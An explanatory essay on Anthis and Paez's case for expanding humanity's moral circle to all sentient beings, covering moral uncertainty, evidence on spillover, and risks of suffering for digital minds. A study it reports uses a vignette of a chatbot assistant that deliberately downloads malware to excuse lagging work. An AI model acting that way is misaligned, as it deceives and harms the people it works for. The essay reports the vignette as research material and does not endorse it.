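# Anthis and Paez on moral circle expansion and the far future

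## What Anthis and Paez propose and their moral case for it

The moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or society gives moral consideration, in varying degrees. Moral circle expansion happens when beings who received little or no consideration come to receive more. The abolition of slavery and women's suffrage are familiar examples. Supporters hope the same will happen for animals, and perhaps one day for computer programs that can feel.

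Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue that people who want to reduce existential risks, particularly risks of astronomical suffering, should prioritise widening humanity's moral circle. The goal is a circle that ideally includes all sentient beings, meaning all beings with a capacity for positive and negative experiences. Someone could agree that all these beings matter but reject the strategy because they think trying to spread this view is a poor use of effort.

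Jacy Reese Anthis was at the University of Chicago when the paper came out and is a co-founder of Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank. Eze Paez, of Pompeu Fabra University in Spain, has written on human duties to wild animals. Sentience Institute began in 2017 with research on farmed animals and added artificial sentience in late 2020. Anthis (2021) announced the paper as foundational for the institute's research, so it is partly the institute's account of why its own work matters.

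The image of circles of concern goes back at least to Hierocles, a second-century Stoic who held that people's duties are strongest towards those closest to them. The idea that the circles grow came much later. In 1869 the historian William Lecky discussed why different ages judge the same act so differently, such as gladiators killing each other for sport. Lecky thought that benevolence had spread over time from the family to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally the treatment of animals. The philosopher Peter Singer used Lecky's passage as an epigraph in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which made the image popular. Singer argued that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect kin and community and has since become a consciously chosen ethic.

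Anthis and Paez add a concern with the very long run to this older idea. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of the future's potential. Anthis and Paez treat suffering risks, or s-risks, as a kind of existential risk in which humanity or its descendants survive and suffering occurs on an astronomical scale. A reader who takes "existential risk" to mean extinction will misread the strategic claim, because wider moral concern would not obviously help prevent an extinction event such as an asteroid impact.

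Anthis and Paez base their case for urgency on how many beings exist now and how many could exist in the future. About 8 billion humans are alive, along with over 100 billion domestic animals (mostly chickens and fishes), perhaps trillions of wild birds and mammals, and perhaps over a quintillion (10^18) insects and other tiny animals. If humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, the human population could reach 10^38, a figure that Anthis and Paez take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That would be 10^20 humans for every insect alive today. Simpler minds need less energy, so the same resources could support even more of them. Some might be digital minds, which run on computers. Anthis and Paez use the term "artificial sentience" for digital minds that can feel. The 10^38 figure assumes that humanity settles the supercluster and is not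 a forecast.

### What counts as an expansion

Anthis and Paez define moral circle expansion in terms of how much moral consideration a community gives to entities, from none to full. A community's moral circle has expanded since an earlier time if, and only if, some entities that received less than full consideration at that time receive more now.

The comparison is always with a particular time, so a circle may have expanded since 1900 and shrunk since 1990. The definition applies whichever attribute the community uses to decide who counts, be it sentience, rationality or simply being alive. It also does not imply that the change is good. A critic who thinks it a mistake to give moral consideration to rivers can still agree that a society that starts doing so has expanded its circle. This neutrality is useful for describing history, but it means that the case for including sentient beings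 needs a separate argument.

The definition also covers only gross expansion, which includes gains in moral consideration but not losses. Anthis and Paez explain why with an example. A society stops giving moral consideration to the 1,000 members of set A and starts giving it to the members of sets B and C, which have 100 members each. The net change is +1 when counting sets but −800 when counting individuals. On the gross definition, the circle has expanded because 200 individuals now receive more consideration than before.

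Anthis and Paez prefer to count individuals because there is no neutral way to draw the sets. Merging B and C into a single set reduces the change in sets from +1 to 0, and splitting A into three sets while keeping B and C separate makes it −1, even though the society has done the same thing in each case. Counting individuals avoids this problem but is difficult over long periods. No chicken alive in 1900 is alive today, so no particular chicken has gone from less consideration to more. Anyone who wants to say that chickens have gained since 1900 has to compare the treatment of chickens as a kind, which again requires choosing sets.

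Under the gross definition, expansion is a very weak measure of progress. A society that enslaved a million people and in the same decade protected a few hundred songbirds would have expanded its moral circle. Anthis and Paez say that one could modify the definition to measure net change, but they do not do so, and it would be hard. Measuring net change would mean answering moral questions that the definition was meant to avoid, such as whether an insect counts for as much as a human and how to weigh a small gain in consideration for many beings against a total loss for a few.

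Anthis and Paez distinguish the attitudinal moral circle, which is whom people say matters, from the behavioural moral circle, which is whom their choices imply matters. Voting falls somewhere between, since it expresses an attitude but has larger consequences than answering a survey. The two circles differ widely for farmed animals. In a 2017 survey, around 87 per cent of US adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do. Yet around 99 per cent of US farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 to 6 per cent since 1999. The survey question measures attitudes imperfectly, because a person can believe that a pig feels pain but deny that its pain matters much. Still, the gap is wide enough that a claim about the moral circle means little unless it specifies which circle.

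Sentience Institute separates an individual's personal moral circle from the societal one, which consists of laws, policies and norms, and is mainly interested in the societal circle. Neither is a neat circle. The institute's *Our Perspective* gives the example of the bald eagle, a national symbol that Americans treat with great care although they give most birds little or none.

### Why all sentient beings

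The moral argument's premises are that all sentient beings matter, at least to some extent, and that humans currently consider the interests of only some of them. If both are true, humans are leaving out beings who matter, and the moral circle ought to grow.

For the premise that all sentient beings matter, Anthis and Paez rely on the philosopher Oscar Horta's argument from relevance. Animal Ethics' *The argument from relevance* sets it out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

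1. Decisions should rest on what is relevant to their effects.
2. Respecting someone means taking into account how a decision could harm or benefit them.
3. What is relevant to this is whether they are capable of being better or worse off.
4. So everyone with that capacity deserves respect.
5. The beings with that capacity are the sentient ones.
6. So sentient beings deserve respect.

Intelligence and social ties affect how a being can suffer. A person can dread a diagnosis, and a being with friends can lose them. But a creature with neither advanced reason nor friends can still feel pain, so it can still be harmed. Using these features to decide who counts would be like giving people driving licences because they are unemployed, an analogy from Animal Ethics.

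Most of the dispute is about step 2. Contextualists, as the philosopher Jeff Sebo describes them in *Moral Circle Explosion*, think that moral standing depends on relationships between particular agents and particular beings. They can object that step 2 assumes the point in dispute, that consideration depends only on whether a being can be harmed or benefited. Rationalists, who think that only beings capable of moral reasoning have standing, can say much the same. But their theory risks excluding infants, as well as adults who lack advanced language and reason. Sebo regards that as enough to reject rationalism as the sole basis of moral standing, and it is probably the most effective argument on the sentientist side.

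Horta's own conclusion is stronger than the one Anthis and Paez draw. According to the Faunalytics summary *Value Relevance And Who Deserves Our Moral Consideration*, Horta holds that sentience is both sufficient and necessary for full moral considerability. Anthis and Paez need only the claim that sentience is sufficient for *some* consideration. Consequentialists, deontologists, and people who care most about happiness, freedom, or justice can all accept this claim. So can environmentalists who think that forests matter in themselves, since it doesn't exclude forests. It does conflict with rationalism, with the view that only humans count, and with any ecocentrism on which individual animals matter only as parts of an ecosystem.

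The other premise is empirical and hard to dispute if one accepts that animals are sentient. Anthis and Paez cite the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, in which a group of neuroscientists stated that humans are not the only animals with the neurological basis of consciousness. Most people nonetheless ignore the interests of most animals.

The argument leaves open how much each being matters. Sebo illustrates the disagreement with a choice between saving an elephant and saving a mouse. Singer holds that equal suffering counts equally, so the only reason to favour the elephant is that it can suffer more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that the elephant's suffering also counts for more, unit for unit, because the elephant has a higher moral status. The premise that all sentient beings matter "to some extent" is compatible with both views, and also with the view that a mouse counts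 for a millionth of a human.

Anthis and Paez say that sentience makes a being considerable in a non-trivial way, and that this gives people strong reasons not to do it serious harm. That is enough to condemn factory farming, but the two-premise argument does not show that every sentient being should receive *full* consideration, as in the society that Sentience Institute hopes for. Full consideration means that a being's interests count fully, even though its treatment may differ from that of others. For very numerous beings, the difference between non-trivial and full consideration is huge. If an insect counts for a billionth of a human, a quintillion insects count for as much as a billion humans. If it counts for a thousandth of that, they count for as much as a million.

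### The risk of expanding too far

A circle can also grow to include the wrong things. Anthis and Paez imagine a community with limited resources which believes that only individuals with some property P have a claim to them. The community changes its mind and shares the resources among a much larger group, many of whom lack P. Suppose there were 1,000 units for 100 recipients, 10 each, and there are now 1,000 recipients with 1 unit each. If the old belief was correct, the community has taken nine-tenths of the rightful share of the original hundred and given it to beings with no claim at all. (The worry presupposes that there are moral truths to get wrong. If moral claims only express attitudes, as some philosophers think, there is no such mistake to make.)

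Their main reply is that a community should expand its circle only when a sound procedure for choosing under moral uncertainty favours doing so. The procedure they have in mind comes from the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, propose to treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. The choice-worthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given moral theory. Its expected choice-worthiness is the average over theories, weighted by one's credence in each:

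EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

Here pᵢ is one's credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choice-worthiness of option A if theory i is true. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. It applies only if each theory specifies how much better one option is than another and these amounts can be compared across theories.

One of MacAskill and Ord's examples happens to be about the moral circle. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. She can give all of it to either, or split it. She is sure that one should add up welfare, and thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it does not count at all. Their welfare figures give these totals:

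| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if chimpanzees do not count | Value if they count fully | Expected value at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is the best option, although it is slightly wrong on both theories. It would beat giving all of it to Anne as long as Susan's credence that Charlotte counts was above 1/49, or about 2 per cent. Anthis and Paez want this kind of result, in which a small chance that a being matters is enough to justify including it when doing so requires little sacrifice.

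But the result depends on how much is lost by splitting the drug. If splitting it left each patient at 25, the expected value of splitting could never exceed Anne's 50, whatever Susan believed about chimpanzees. The over-expansion objection is about inclusion that, likewise, leaves the original group much worse off. Anthis and Paez assert that the procedure favours including all sentient beings, without giving any credences or saying how much the original group would lose. Their reason is that a wider circle gives collective decisions a greater chance of being morally justified. That sounds closer to the rule of picking whichever option is most likely to be permissible, which MacAskill and Ord reject because it ignores how much is at stake. The paper's own definition allows a better defence, since consideration comes in degrees and a community can include a being by giving its interests modest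 weight, without giving it an equal share of everything.

The two conditions cause less trouble here than one might expect. MacAskill and Ord point out that theories are easy to compare when they differ only over who counts. For example, utilitarianism and a variant that ignores Richard Nixon's welfare assign the same value to everybody else's, which gives them a common scale. The same is true when two utilitarians disagree about whether chickens count. But the rule may not apply to a dispute between a utilitarian and a Kantian who thinks that only rational agents have moral standing.

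Anthis and Paez add that people who follow the procedure and still get it wrong are not blameworthy, since they did all they rationally could. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, say the same of Susan, provided she really did her best to find out what was right, because merely being certain is no excuse. The community in the resource example may therefore be blameless, but the hundred people have still lost nine-tenths of their share.

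Their last reply is that wrongful exclusion has historically been far more common than wrongful inclusion, so a policy of expansion counters the more common error. Sebo agrees, and adds that treating someone as an object is worse than treating an object as someone. The argument has some weight, but people judge past errors by today's standards, and a society with a wide circle will find its ancestors' circles too narrow. Past inclusions that now look mistaken are also easy to overlook. Anthis and Paez mention elsewhere that some societies have come to care less about supernatural entities. If those entities never existed, whatever people gave up for their sake was a loss caused by over-inclusion.

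The hardest test is the number of beings who might be sentient, which runs to quintillions. Sebo argues that people should give at least some consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, and should prioritise those more likely to matter, other things equal. Vertebrates clearly qualify, and octopuses probably do. Sebo is very unsure about insects. He gives plants and nematodes, which are worms with a few hundred neurons, a low but nonzero probability of sentience. AI systems may come to qualify as the technology advances. Sebo leaves open what probability counts as negligible and exactly how to weigh a small chance of sentience.

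Suppose that an insect has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient and, if it is, counts for a millionth of a human. A quintillion insects then have an expected weight of 10 billion humans, more than all the people alive. Used in this way, expected choice-worthiness no longer answers the over-expansion objection and may well cause over-expansion, with most resources going to beings who probably feel nothing. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, discusses a related problem, that utilitarians may have to prefer a vast population of insects to a smaller one of humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, argue that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization", and they note that one might find this absurd enough to reject the principles. MacAskill and Ord discuss the general problem that a theory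 with enormous stakes dominates the sum however unlikely it is. They reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution in that case either.

None of this weakens the case for chickens, pigs and fishes much. Scientists and philosophers widely accept that vertebrates are likely to be sentient, and avoiding the worst treatment of farmed animals would not impoverish anyone in the way the resource example requires. The objection is stronger when the beings are more numerous and their sentience is more doubtful. A large share of the beings in the far future, which Anthis and Paez care most about, could fit that description.

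## Whether concern for one group leads to concern for others

A campaign today can help beings who might live thousands of years from now only if it changes people's values in a way that lasts and eventually reaches those beings. Anthis and Paez split this into two processes. First, when people care more about a group, they treat it better, as when concern for enslaved people led to abolition. Second, that progress makes it easier to include other groups, so abolition might lead to more concern for animals centuries later. Psychologists call this kind of transfer moral spillover, which Manoli and Pauketat (2023), in *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, define as the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviours from one setting to another, such as from one being to another or from a group today to related groups in the future.

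The argument about the far future depends on concern for one group spreading to others. A campaign that helps only hens may be well worth running, but it does not help digital minds in the year 3000. Campaigning for digital minds directly would depend less on this spread, but people's concern would still have to extend from the systems they can picture now to whatever exists later.

Anthis and Paez regard the direct effect as fairly obvious. People who cared enough about the victims of an atrocity would not commit it, provided they had the means to avoid it. But believing that an animal can suffer is evidently too weak a form of concern to change what most people eat. Most US adults agree that farmed animals feel pain much as humans do, yet few are vegetarian. An advocate could therefore widen the attitudinal circle and have little effect on the behavioural one.

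### Evidence from history

Anthis and Paez begin their case for spillover with people who were ahead of their time on several issues. The utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill supported the abolition of slavery, equality between men and women, the decriminalisation of homosexuality and moral consideration for animals. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, helped found what is now the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. George Thorndike Angell, an American opponent of slavery, founded a similar society in Massachusetts.

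These cases show that one person can care about very different groups, but they are much weaker evidence that one concern caused the other. Bentham published his remarks on animals in 1789, eighteen years before Parliament outlawed the slave trade, so the success of abolition cannot have prompted them. More likely, the principle that suffering counts whoever suffers led him to both positions. Wilberforce is a better example of spillover, since the animal society was founded in 1824, after the ban, and a successful movement can pass on its members, methods and confidence. But Anthis and Paez picked these people because they held both concerns, and a fair test would also count the abolitionists who did nothing for animals.

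Anthis and Paez also consider the possibility that economic growth or technology drove each expansion separately. They answer with the historian Seymour Drescher's work on the British slave trade. If Britain had ended the trade for economic reasons, the trade would probably have been failing, but it was highly profitable in the years before 1807. They conclude that abolition came mainly from a social movement with moral aims. This is good evidence for the direct effect, because moral concern prevailed over a strong financial interest, but it isn't evidence about whether abolition later made anyone kinder to animals.

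They also see signs that progress among humans is now extending to animals. When the zoologist Donald Griffin wrote about animal awareness in 1981, other scientists widely dismissed him, although he was famous for discovering echolocation in bats. By 2012 the idea was respectable enough for scientists to endorse it in the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. But scientists may have changed their minds because they learned more about animals, in which case the inclusion of more humans had little to do with the shift.

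Anthis and Paez also list several historical cases in which concern has narrowed. Some societies now care less than they used to about supernatural beings, the natural environment and the wishes of dead relatives. Some ancient Roman philosophers included all animals in their discussions of natural rights, whereas modern philosophers favoured a sphere of justice that left animals out.

Factory farming is the most serious case against the spillover claim. Anthis and Paez concede that the behavioural circle has clearly narrowed if one counts the more than 100 billion animals on factory farms, even though the attitudinal circle seems to be growing in some societies. The timing is also a problem for the claim, because industrial animal farming grew enormously in the second half of the twentieth century, when women, racial minorities and gay people were winning rights in many of the same countries.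 A defender can reply that cheap meat and rising incomes outweighed a real improvement in attitudes, or that spillover takes centuries. Either could be true, but an effect that slow or that easily outweighed is hard to confirm or rely on.

Concern also spreads unevenly among animals. Many people in the West are repelled by the idea of eating dogs, but generations of affection for dogs have not done much for pigs, and hardly anyone discusses the welfare of fish. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, note that valuing pets above other animals is only moderately correlated with valuing humans above animals, which suggests that the two attitudes are partly distinct.

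### Evidence from psychology

The psychological case starts from speciesism, the assignment of different moral worth to individuals because of their species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a scale to measure it and gave it to 242 American adults, along with established scales for other attitudes. People who scored higher on speciesism also tended to score higher on racism (r = 0.32), sexism (r = 0.41) and homophobia (r = 0.17). The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0.32 means one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. They also tended to score higher on social dominance orientation, a general preference for some groups ranking above others (r = 0.42), and lower on empathic concern (r = −0.46).

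Speciesism and racism are correlated, but this does not show that reducing one would reduce the other. The correlations compare different people at one moment, whereas spillover is a change over time. A third factor could also produce both prejudices. Suppose that a liking for hierarchy makes someone look down on both immigrants and pigs. An advocate might persuade this person that pigs matter without changing their liking for hierarchy, and their view of immigrants would stay the same.

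Caviola and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they controlled for social dominance orientation, speciesism no longer correlated significantly with racism or homophobia, though it still did with sexism and empathic concern. If a general attitude to hierarchy underlies these prejudices, advocates who want concern to spread would do better to try to change that attitude than to build concern for one group at a time.

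The psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson propose a more direct causal link in their Interspecies Model of Prejudice. On their model, the belief in a deep divide between humans and animals makes it possible to dehumanise other people. Calling people rats or apes excludes them from moral concern only because the speaker already excludes rats and apes. Narrowing the divide should therefore also help the people whom others compare to animals.

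Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, tested whether narrowing the perceived divide between humans and animals widens moral concern. In one of their three studies, students at an Australian university read an editorial that either likened animals to humans (animals make choices and understand cause and effect, as humans do) or likened humans to animals (hunger and lust drive human behaviour too). The students then marked which animals on a list they felt morally obliged to care about. Those who read that animals are like humans marked 15.0 animals on average, compared with 10.1 in the other group, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. In another study, the researchers reported that the framing also affected concern for marginalised groups of humans.

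This study comes closest to demonstrating spillover between animals and humans, but its evidence is fragile. The analysis covered 49 students, after the researchers excluded two from the humans-are-like-animals group who marked more than 23 animals each. Including those two would shrink the gap from about five animals to under four. The study also had no control group that read neither editorial, so one framing may have lowered concern rather than the other raising it. Even a solid effect on human outgroups would not show that caring about animals *causes* people to care about other humans, since one editorial could change both attitudes separately.

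Anthis and Paez also draw on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which measures how far a person's moral concern extends. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, asked people to place 30 entities in one of four zones: an inner circle worth 3 points, an outer circle worth 2, the fringes of concern worth 1, and outside the moral boundary, worth nothing. Totals can therefore run from 0 to 90. In their first study, 117 Americans averaged 44. The average ranking, from most concern to least, was:

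1. family and friends
2. the ingroup
3. revered people
4. stigmatised people
5. the outgroup
6. highly sentient animals
7. the natural environment
8. less sentient animals
9. plants
10. villains

Sentience clearly isn't the only thing that people go by. The environment outranks the less sentient animals, and villains, who can suffer as much as anyone, come below plants. A circle might therefore widen a long way by taking in forests and rivers and still leave out many beings who can feel. (New Zealand's recognition of the Whanganui River as a legal person is one of the examples with which Crimston and colleagues open their paper.)

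The scale also lets respondents put everyone in the inner circle, even though people have limited time and money to give. *Cultivating Multigenerational Moral Expansion*, a set of three studies with 8,775 participants, therefore measured concern both with and without a fixed total to divide. Some participants played the leader of a committee that protects future generations, and others worked through a thought exercise about reducing harm to people not yet born. Both exercises increased concern for future generations, and the last study replicated the thought exercise's effect across five countries. When participants had to divide a fixed amount of concern, the gain for future people came at the expense of the ingroup. The researchers also found some increase in concern for beings alive now.

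These results suggest that quite simple appeals can raise concern for people in the distant future, which is encouraging for Anthis and Paez. But future people are still human, and a response to an exercise is very different from a change in a society's values. The loss to the ingroup also has a parallel outside the laboratory. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compared ordinary people with effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The effective altruists expressed more concern for outgroups, villains and animals of every kind, and less for their own friends and family. It may be harder to persuade people to widen their concern if doing so comes at the expense of those closest to them.

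### From animals to digital minds

The transfer of concern that matters most for the far future is from animals, or humans, to digital minds. Sentience Institute's researchers have run the most relevant experiments, often with Anthis as a co-author, and the results give little support to the institute's strategy. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis asked people to imagine the perspective of a farmed pig in one experiment and of an intelligent artificial entity in another. Neither exercise had an overall effect on moral attitudes, compared with staying objective or receiving no such instruction. A further analysis indicated that perspective taking improved attitudes indirectly, through empathy and a sense of overlap with the other being, but a campaigner needs an overall effect.

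Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested spillover itself, using bad behaviour. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about a workplace assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and in the other it followed standard procedure. Participants then rated how far assistants of that kind deserve moral concern, on a scale from 1 to 7. The misconduct lowered the average for chatbot assistants from 3.82 to 3.45 and the average for human assistants by about the same amount. The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general:

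| Who misbehaved, and whom participants rated | Moral concern after neutral conduct | Moral concern after misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| An AI; AIs in general | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| A human; humans in general | 6.59 | 6.34 (not a significant change) |

Spillover does happen, and it can shrink the moral circle as well as widen it. Manoli and colleagues suggest that it requires some perceived similarity. People may see AIs as much alike and so hold one AI's misconduct against the rest, whereas they know that humans vary. If spillover does depend on perceived similarity, concern for chickens is less likely to extend to software, because the two have little in common on the surface.

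Neither experiment tested a transfer from animals to AIs. The closest evidence Manoli and colleagues cite is a study by Chernyak and Gary, which found that children with a pet dog treated robot dogs better than other children did. The finding is suggestive, but families with dogs may differ in other ways. Robot dogs are also designed to resemble dogs, whereas a digital mind running on a server might not resemble anything people have cared for.

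Surveys show that AI faces a different obstacle from farmed animals, because few people seem to think the AI systems they use can feel. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) questioned 3,500 people in the United States over one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. Moral concern for the well-being of AI was already higher than predicted in 2021, but for the questions about how people should treat *sentient* AI, respondents had to suppose that the system could feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock.

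Most Americans believe that farmed animals can feel, but still eat them. With digital minds, people may be willing in principle to care but fail to recognise which beings qualify. A campaign that persuaded people to act on their beliefs about animals would not necessarily help them recognise digital minds.

According to Sentience Institute, AIMS also includes questions about the moral consideration of animals, so researchers can check whether people who care more about animals also care more about AI. Any link they found would still be only a correlation. A proper test would increase people's concern for animals without mentioning AI, then measure their attitudes to AI months or years later.

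### The practical advice

Anthis and Paez recommend that practical work begin with beings at the edge of today's moral circle: the global poor, animals, and the future generations whom climate change will affect. They single out farmed animals because concern for them "may be the gateway" to concern for very different sentient beings in the future. Farmed animals are a good place to start for their own sake, given their numbers and how people treat them, and taking a chicken's pain seriously could weaken the assumption that only humanlike minds matter. But the "may" is necessary, because no experiment described here shows that concern for farmed animals leads to concern for such different beings. Some critics also doubt that farmed animal work is the best way to improve the prospects of digital minds.

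Anthis and Paez also advise campaigning for legal personhood for animals. A victory might directly help only a few individuals, but it could set a precedent for artificial beings with a similar social and political status. This spillover works through institutions, so it requires judges to accept the precedent but does not require the public to see any likeness between animals and programs. Leenaert recounts that some judges were sympathetic in the case of Happy, an elephant whose lawyers sought personhood for her, but that one important reason for refusing was that the consequences for society would be too vast. Leenaert concludes that some people should think about the moral status of AIs now, before society depends on them too heavily to think clearly. This is an argument for working on digital minds directly, alongside any work on animals.

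Anthis and Paez want institutions to include wider groups of beings in their constitutions, charters and policies. They also call for more research on which strategies work, and for a larger movement of people who specialise in the subject. Finally, they suggest that advocates stress how the causes of inclusion are connected, instead of discussing each one in isolation. This fits the psychological evidence better than the gateway idea does. If a liking for hierarchy underlies several prejudices, an argument against ranking beings by group might weaken all of them, whereas an argument about hens might change only how people regard hens.

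How advocates compare humans and animals will matter. In experiments by Bastian and colleagues, people cared about more animals after reading that animals are like humans than after reading that humans are like animals. The meat industry has used the second comparison to its advantage. In an Australian television advertisement, the actor Sam Neill danced with an orangutan and said that humans eat red meat by instinct. Australians' annual spending on beef and lamb rose from $8 billion to $9 billion over the two years around the campaign.

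## How the moral circle could develop and what the far future would then hold

Even if concern for one group leads to concern for others, the process could stop or reverse. Anthis and Paez discuss backsliding, in which the circle loses groups that had made real gains, and stagnation, in which it keeps growing but never reaches all sentient beings. The remaining possibility is that it reaches them all. Anthis and Paez think major backsliding is not very likely, but that there may be a large chance of stagnation.

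### Backsliding

Women, people of colour and children are their examples of groups who could lose their place. They doubt that this will happen because of five forces that the psychologist Steven Pinker credits with moral progress:

- the Leviathan, a strong government with a monopoly on violence
- commerce, which gives people a reason to keep their trading partners alive
- feminisation, the growing influence of women
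- cosmopolitanism, or contact with other people's lives through travel, reading and the media
- the "escalator of reason", the growing use of reason in human affairs

Anthis and Paez expect these forces to continue. They acknowledge that a nuclear war or severe climate change could fundamentally change society, but are unsure in which direction. Survivors with advanced technology and few resources might become tribal and authoritarian, or the shared ordeal might bring them closer.

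History is less reassuring. Magnus Vinding's *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes* compares Germany in 1900 with Germany in 1942. Antisemitism was already widespread in 1900, but Vinding suspects that the average German would have thought it very unlikely that the country would commit atrocities on such a scale four decades later. German Jews had had legal equality since 1871, so the genocide was backsliding in the sense Anthis and Paez mean. Germany also had a strong government, extensive foreign trade and some of the best universities in the world. Several of Pinker's forces were therefore present, but they did not prevent the genocide, which the government itself carried out.

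One country's moral collapse does not refute a claim about humanity's long-run direction, and the Nazi regime lasted only twelve years. But the regime fell because other countries defeated it. If a single government or AI system ever controlled the whole world, there would be no outside power to defeat it.

Pinker's forces also protect some beings much better than others. Commerce protects those with something to trade, and governments protect those the law recognises. A digital mind owned by a company might have nothing to trade and no legal recognition. The forces could therefore keep women and minorities inside the circle indefinitely without bringing in digital minds.

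### Stagnation

Digital minds are also Anthis and Paez's main example of stagnation. A sentient program might be so unlike a human that people would not care enough about it, or even realise that it could feel. In 2018 Anthis put the chance that the circle never reaches all sentient beings at around 5 to 30 per cent, and said the figure relied heavily on intuition. Even at those odds, stagnation is the main danger because of how many beings it could harm.

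Another reason to expect progress to stop at about this point is that the beings still excluded may be unable to campaign for themselves. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, discusses this problem. Many oppressed groups gained better treatment partly because they persuaded, protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Designers could make digital minds that never complain. Most societies do protect infants, who cannot campaign either, but infants have parents who speak for them.

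Vinding also discusses people who argued for all sentient beings long ago. The Buddhist monk Shantideva did so around the year 700, and 1,300 years later most of humanity is still far from living by the idea. Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore argued against exploiting animals before factory farming existed. Moore predicted in 1906 that such views would one day become "Public Opinion and Law", but exploitation grew to a far greater scale in the twentieth century. Vinding notes that both writers seem to have concentrated on the abuses of their own time rather than on preventing worse ones.

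These cases support the worry about stagnation, but they also count against the remedy Anthis and Paez propose, because Shantideva, Gompertz and Moore were all trying to expand the moral circle. A defender could say that the three had few allies and no organised movement, or that animals would be even worse off today without them. Still, Vinding reports becoming much more pessimistic about the power of compassionate arguments after years of animal advocacy.

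### From exclusion to astronomical suffering

Leaving digital minds out of the circle would not in itself make them suffer. For stagnation to produce an s-risk, several things would have to be true together:

1. People, or their descendants, create digital minds because they are useful.
2. Some of these minds can feel.
3. The people in charge do not recognise this, or do not care.
4. The work, or the way the minds are built or motivated, makes them suffer.
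5. There are astronomically many of them.

Anthis and Paez imagine digital minds used as workers on galactic-scale construction projects, as entertainment, or as experimental subjects. They compare this to factory farming, where the suffering is a by-product. Producers breed chickens to grow very fast because this is profitable, and some of the birds collapse under their own weight or die because their organs cannot keep up with their muscles.

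Step 4 is the easiest to doubt. Evolution gave chickens the capacity for pain, whereas engineers would have much more control over what a digital mind feels. Forethought considers the possibility that digital minds could enjoy their servitude, but adds that such servitude might still be bad. Anthis, however, has suggested that punishment may motivate a workforce better than reward does, while granting that this could be a quirk of how life evolved on Earth. Step 4 also depends heavily on step 3, because engineers who do not believe that a system can feel will not look for signs of suffering or accept a slower or more expensive design to avoid it.

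AI developers already disagree about step 3. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants its AI model Claude to have. Anthropic wrote in it that it was unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally, but that the question was "live enough to warrant caution". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, quotes this passage to attack it in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He says that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that people may be unable to control a system that believes it has rights.

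Anthropic has since gone further. *Is AI conscious?* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the company's usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models since 12 November. The rule applies only in extreme cases, where a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It would not prevent the exploitation that Anthis and Paez fear most, which has an obvious purpose and makes money.

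In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot count as a person (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The bill would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, which is a sensible aim whatever one thinks about AI sentience. But the rule against personhood would apply even to a future system that could feel, and it would block the legal route from animals to digital minds that Anthis and Paez recommend.

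People might also create suffering on purpose. Anthis and Paez discuss "dolorium", hypothetical computer hardware designed to produce as much suffering as possible, for revenge, blackmail or sadism. They say this may be the most hazardous kind of s-risk. It differs from exploitation because the perpetrator knows that the victims can feel and harms them for that reason.

Moral circle expansion is less clearly a solution to this danger. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can extort resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat large numbers of animals, and the threat works only because Bob cares. A campaign that created many more people like Bob without changing Alice would give her more people to extort. The campaign would help if it also persuaded Alice, or if the new supporters used their influence to outlaw such threats. Moral circle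 expansion is therefore much better suited to reducing s-risks from exploitation than s-risks from deliberate cruelty.

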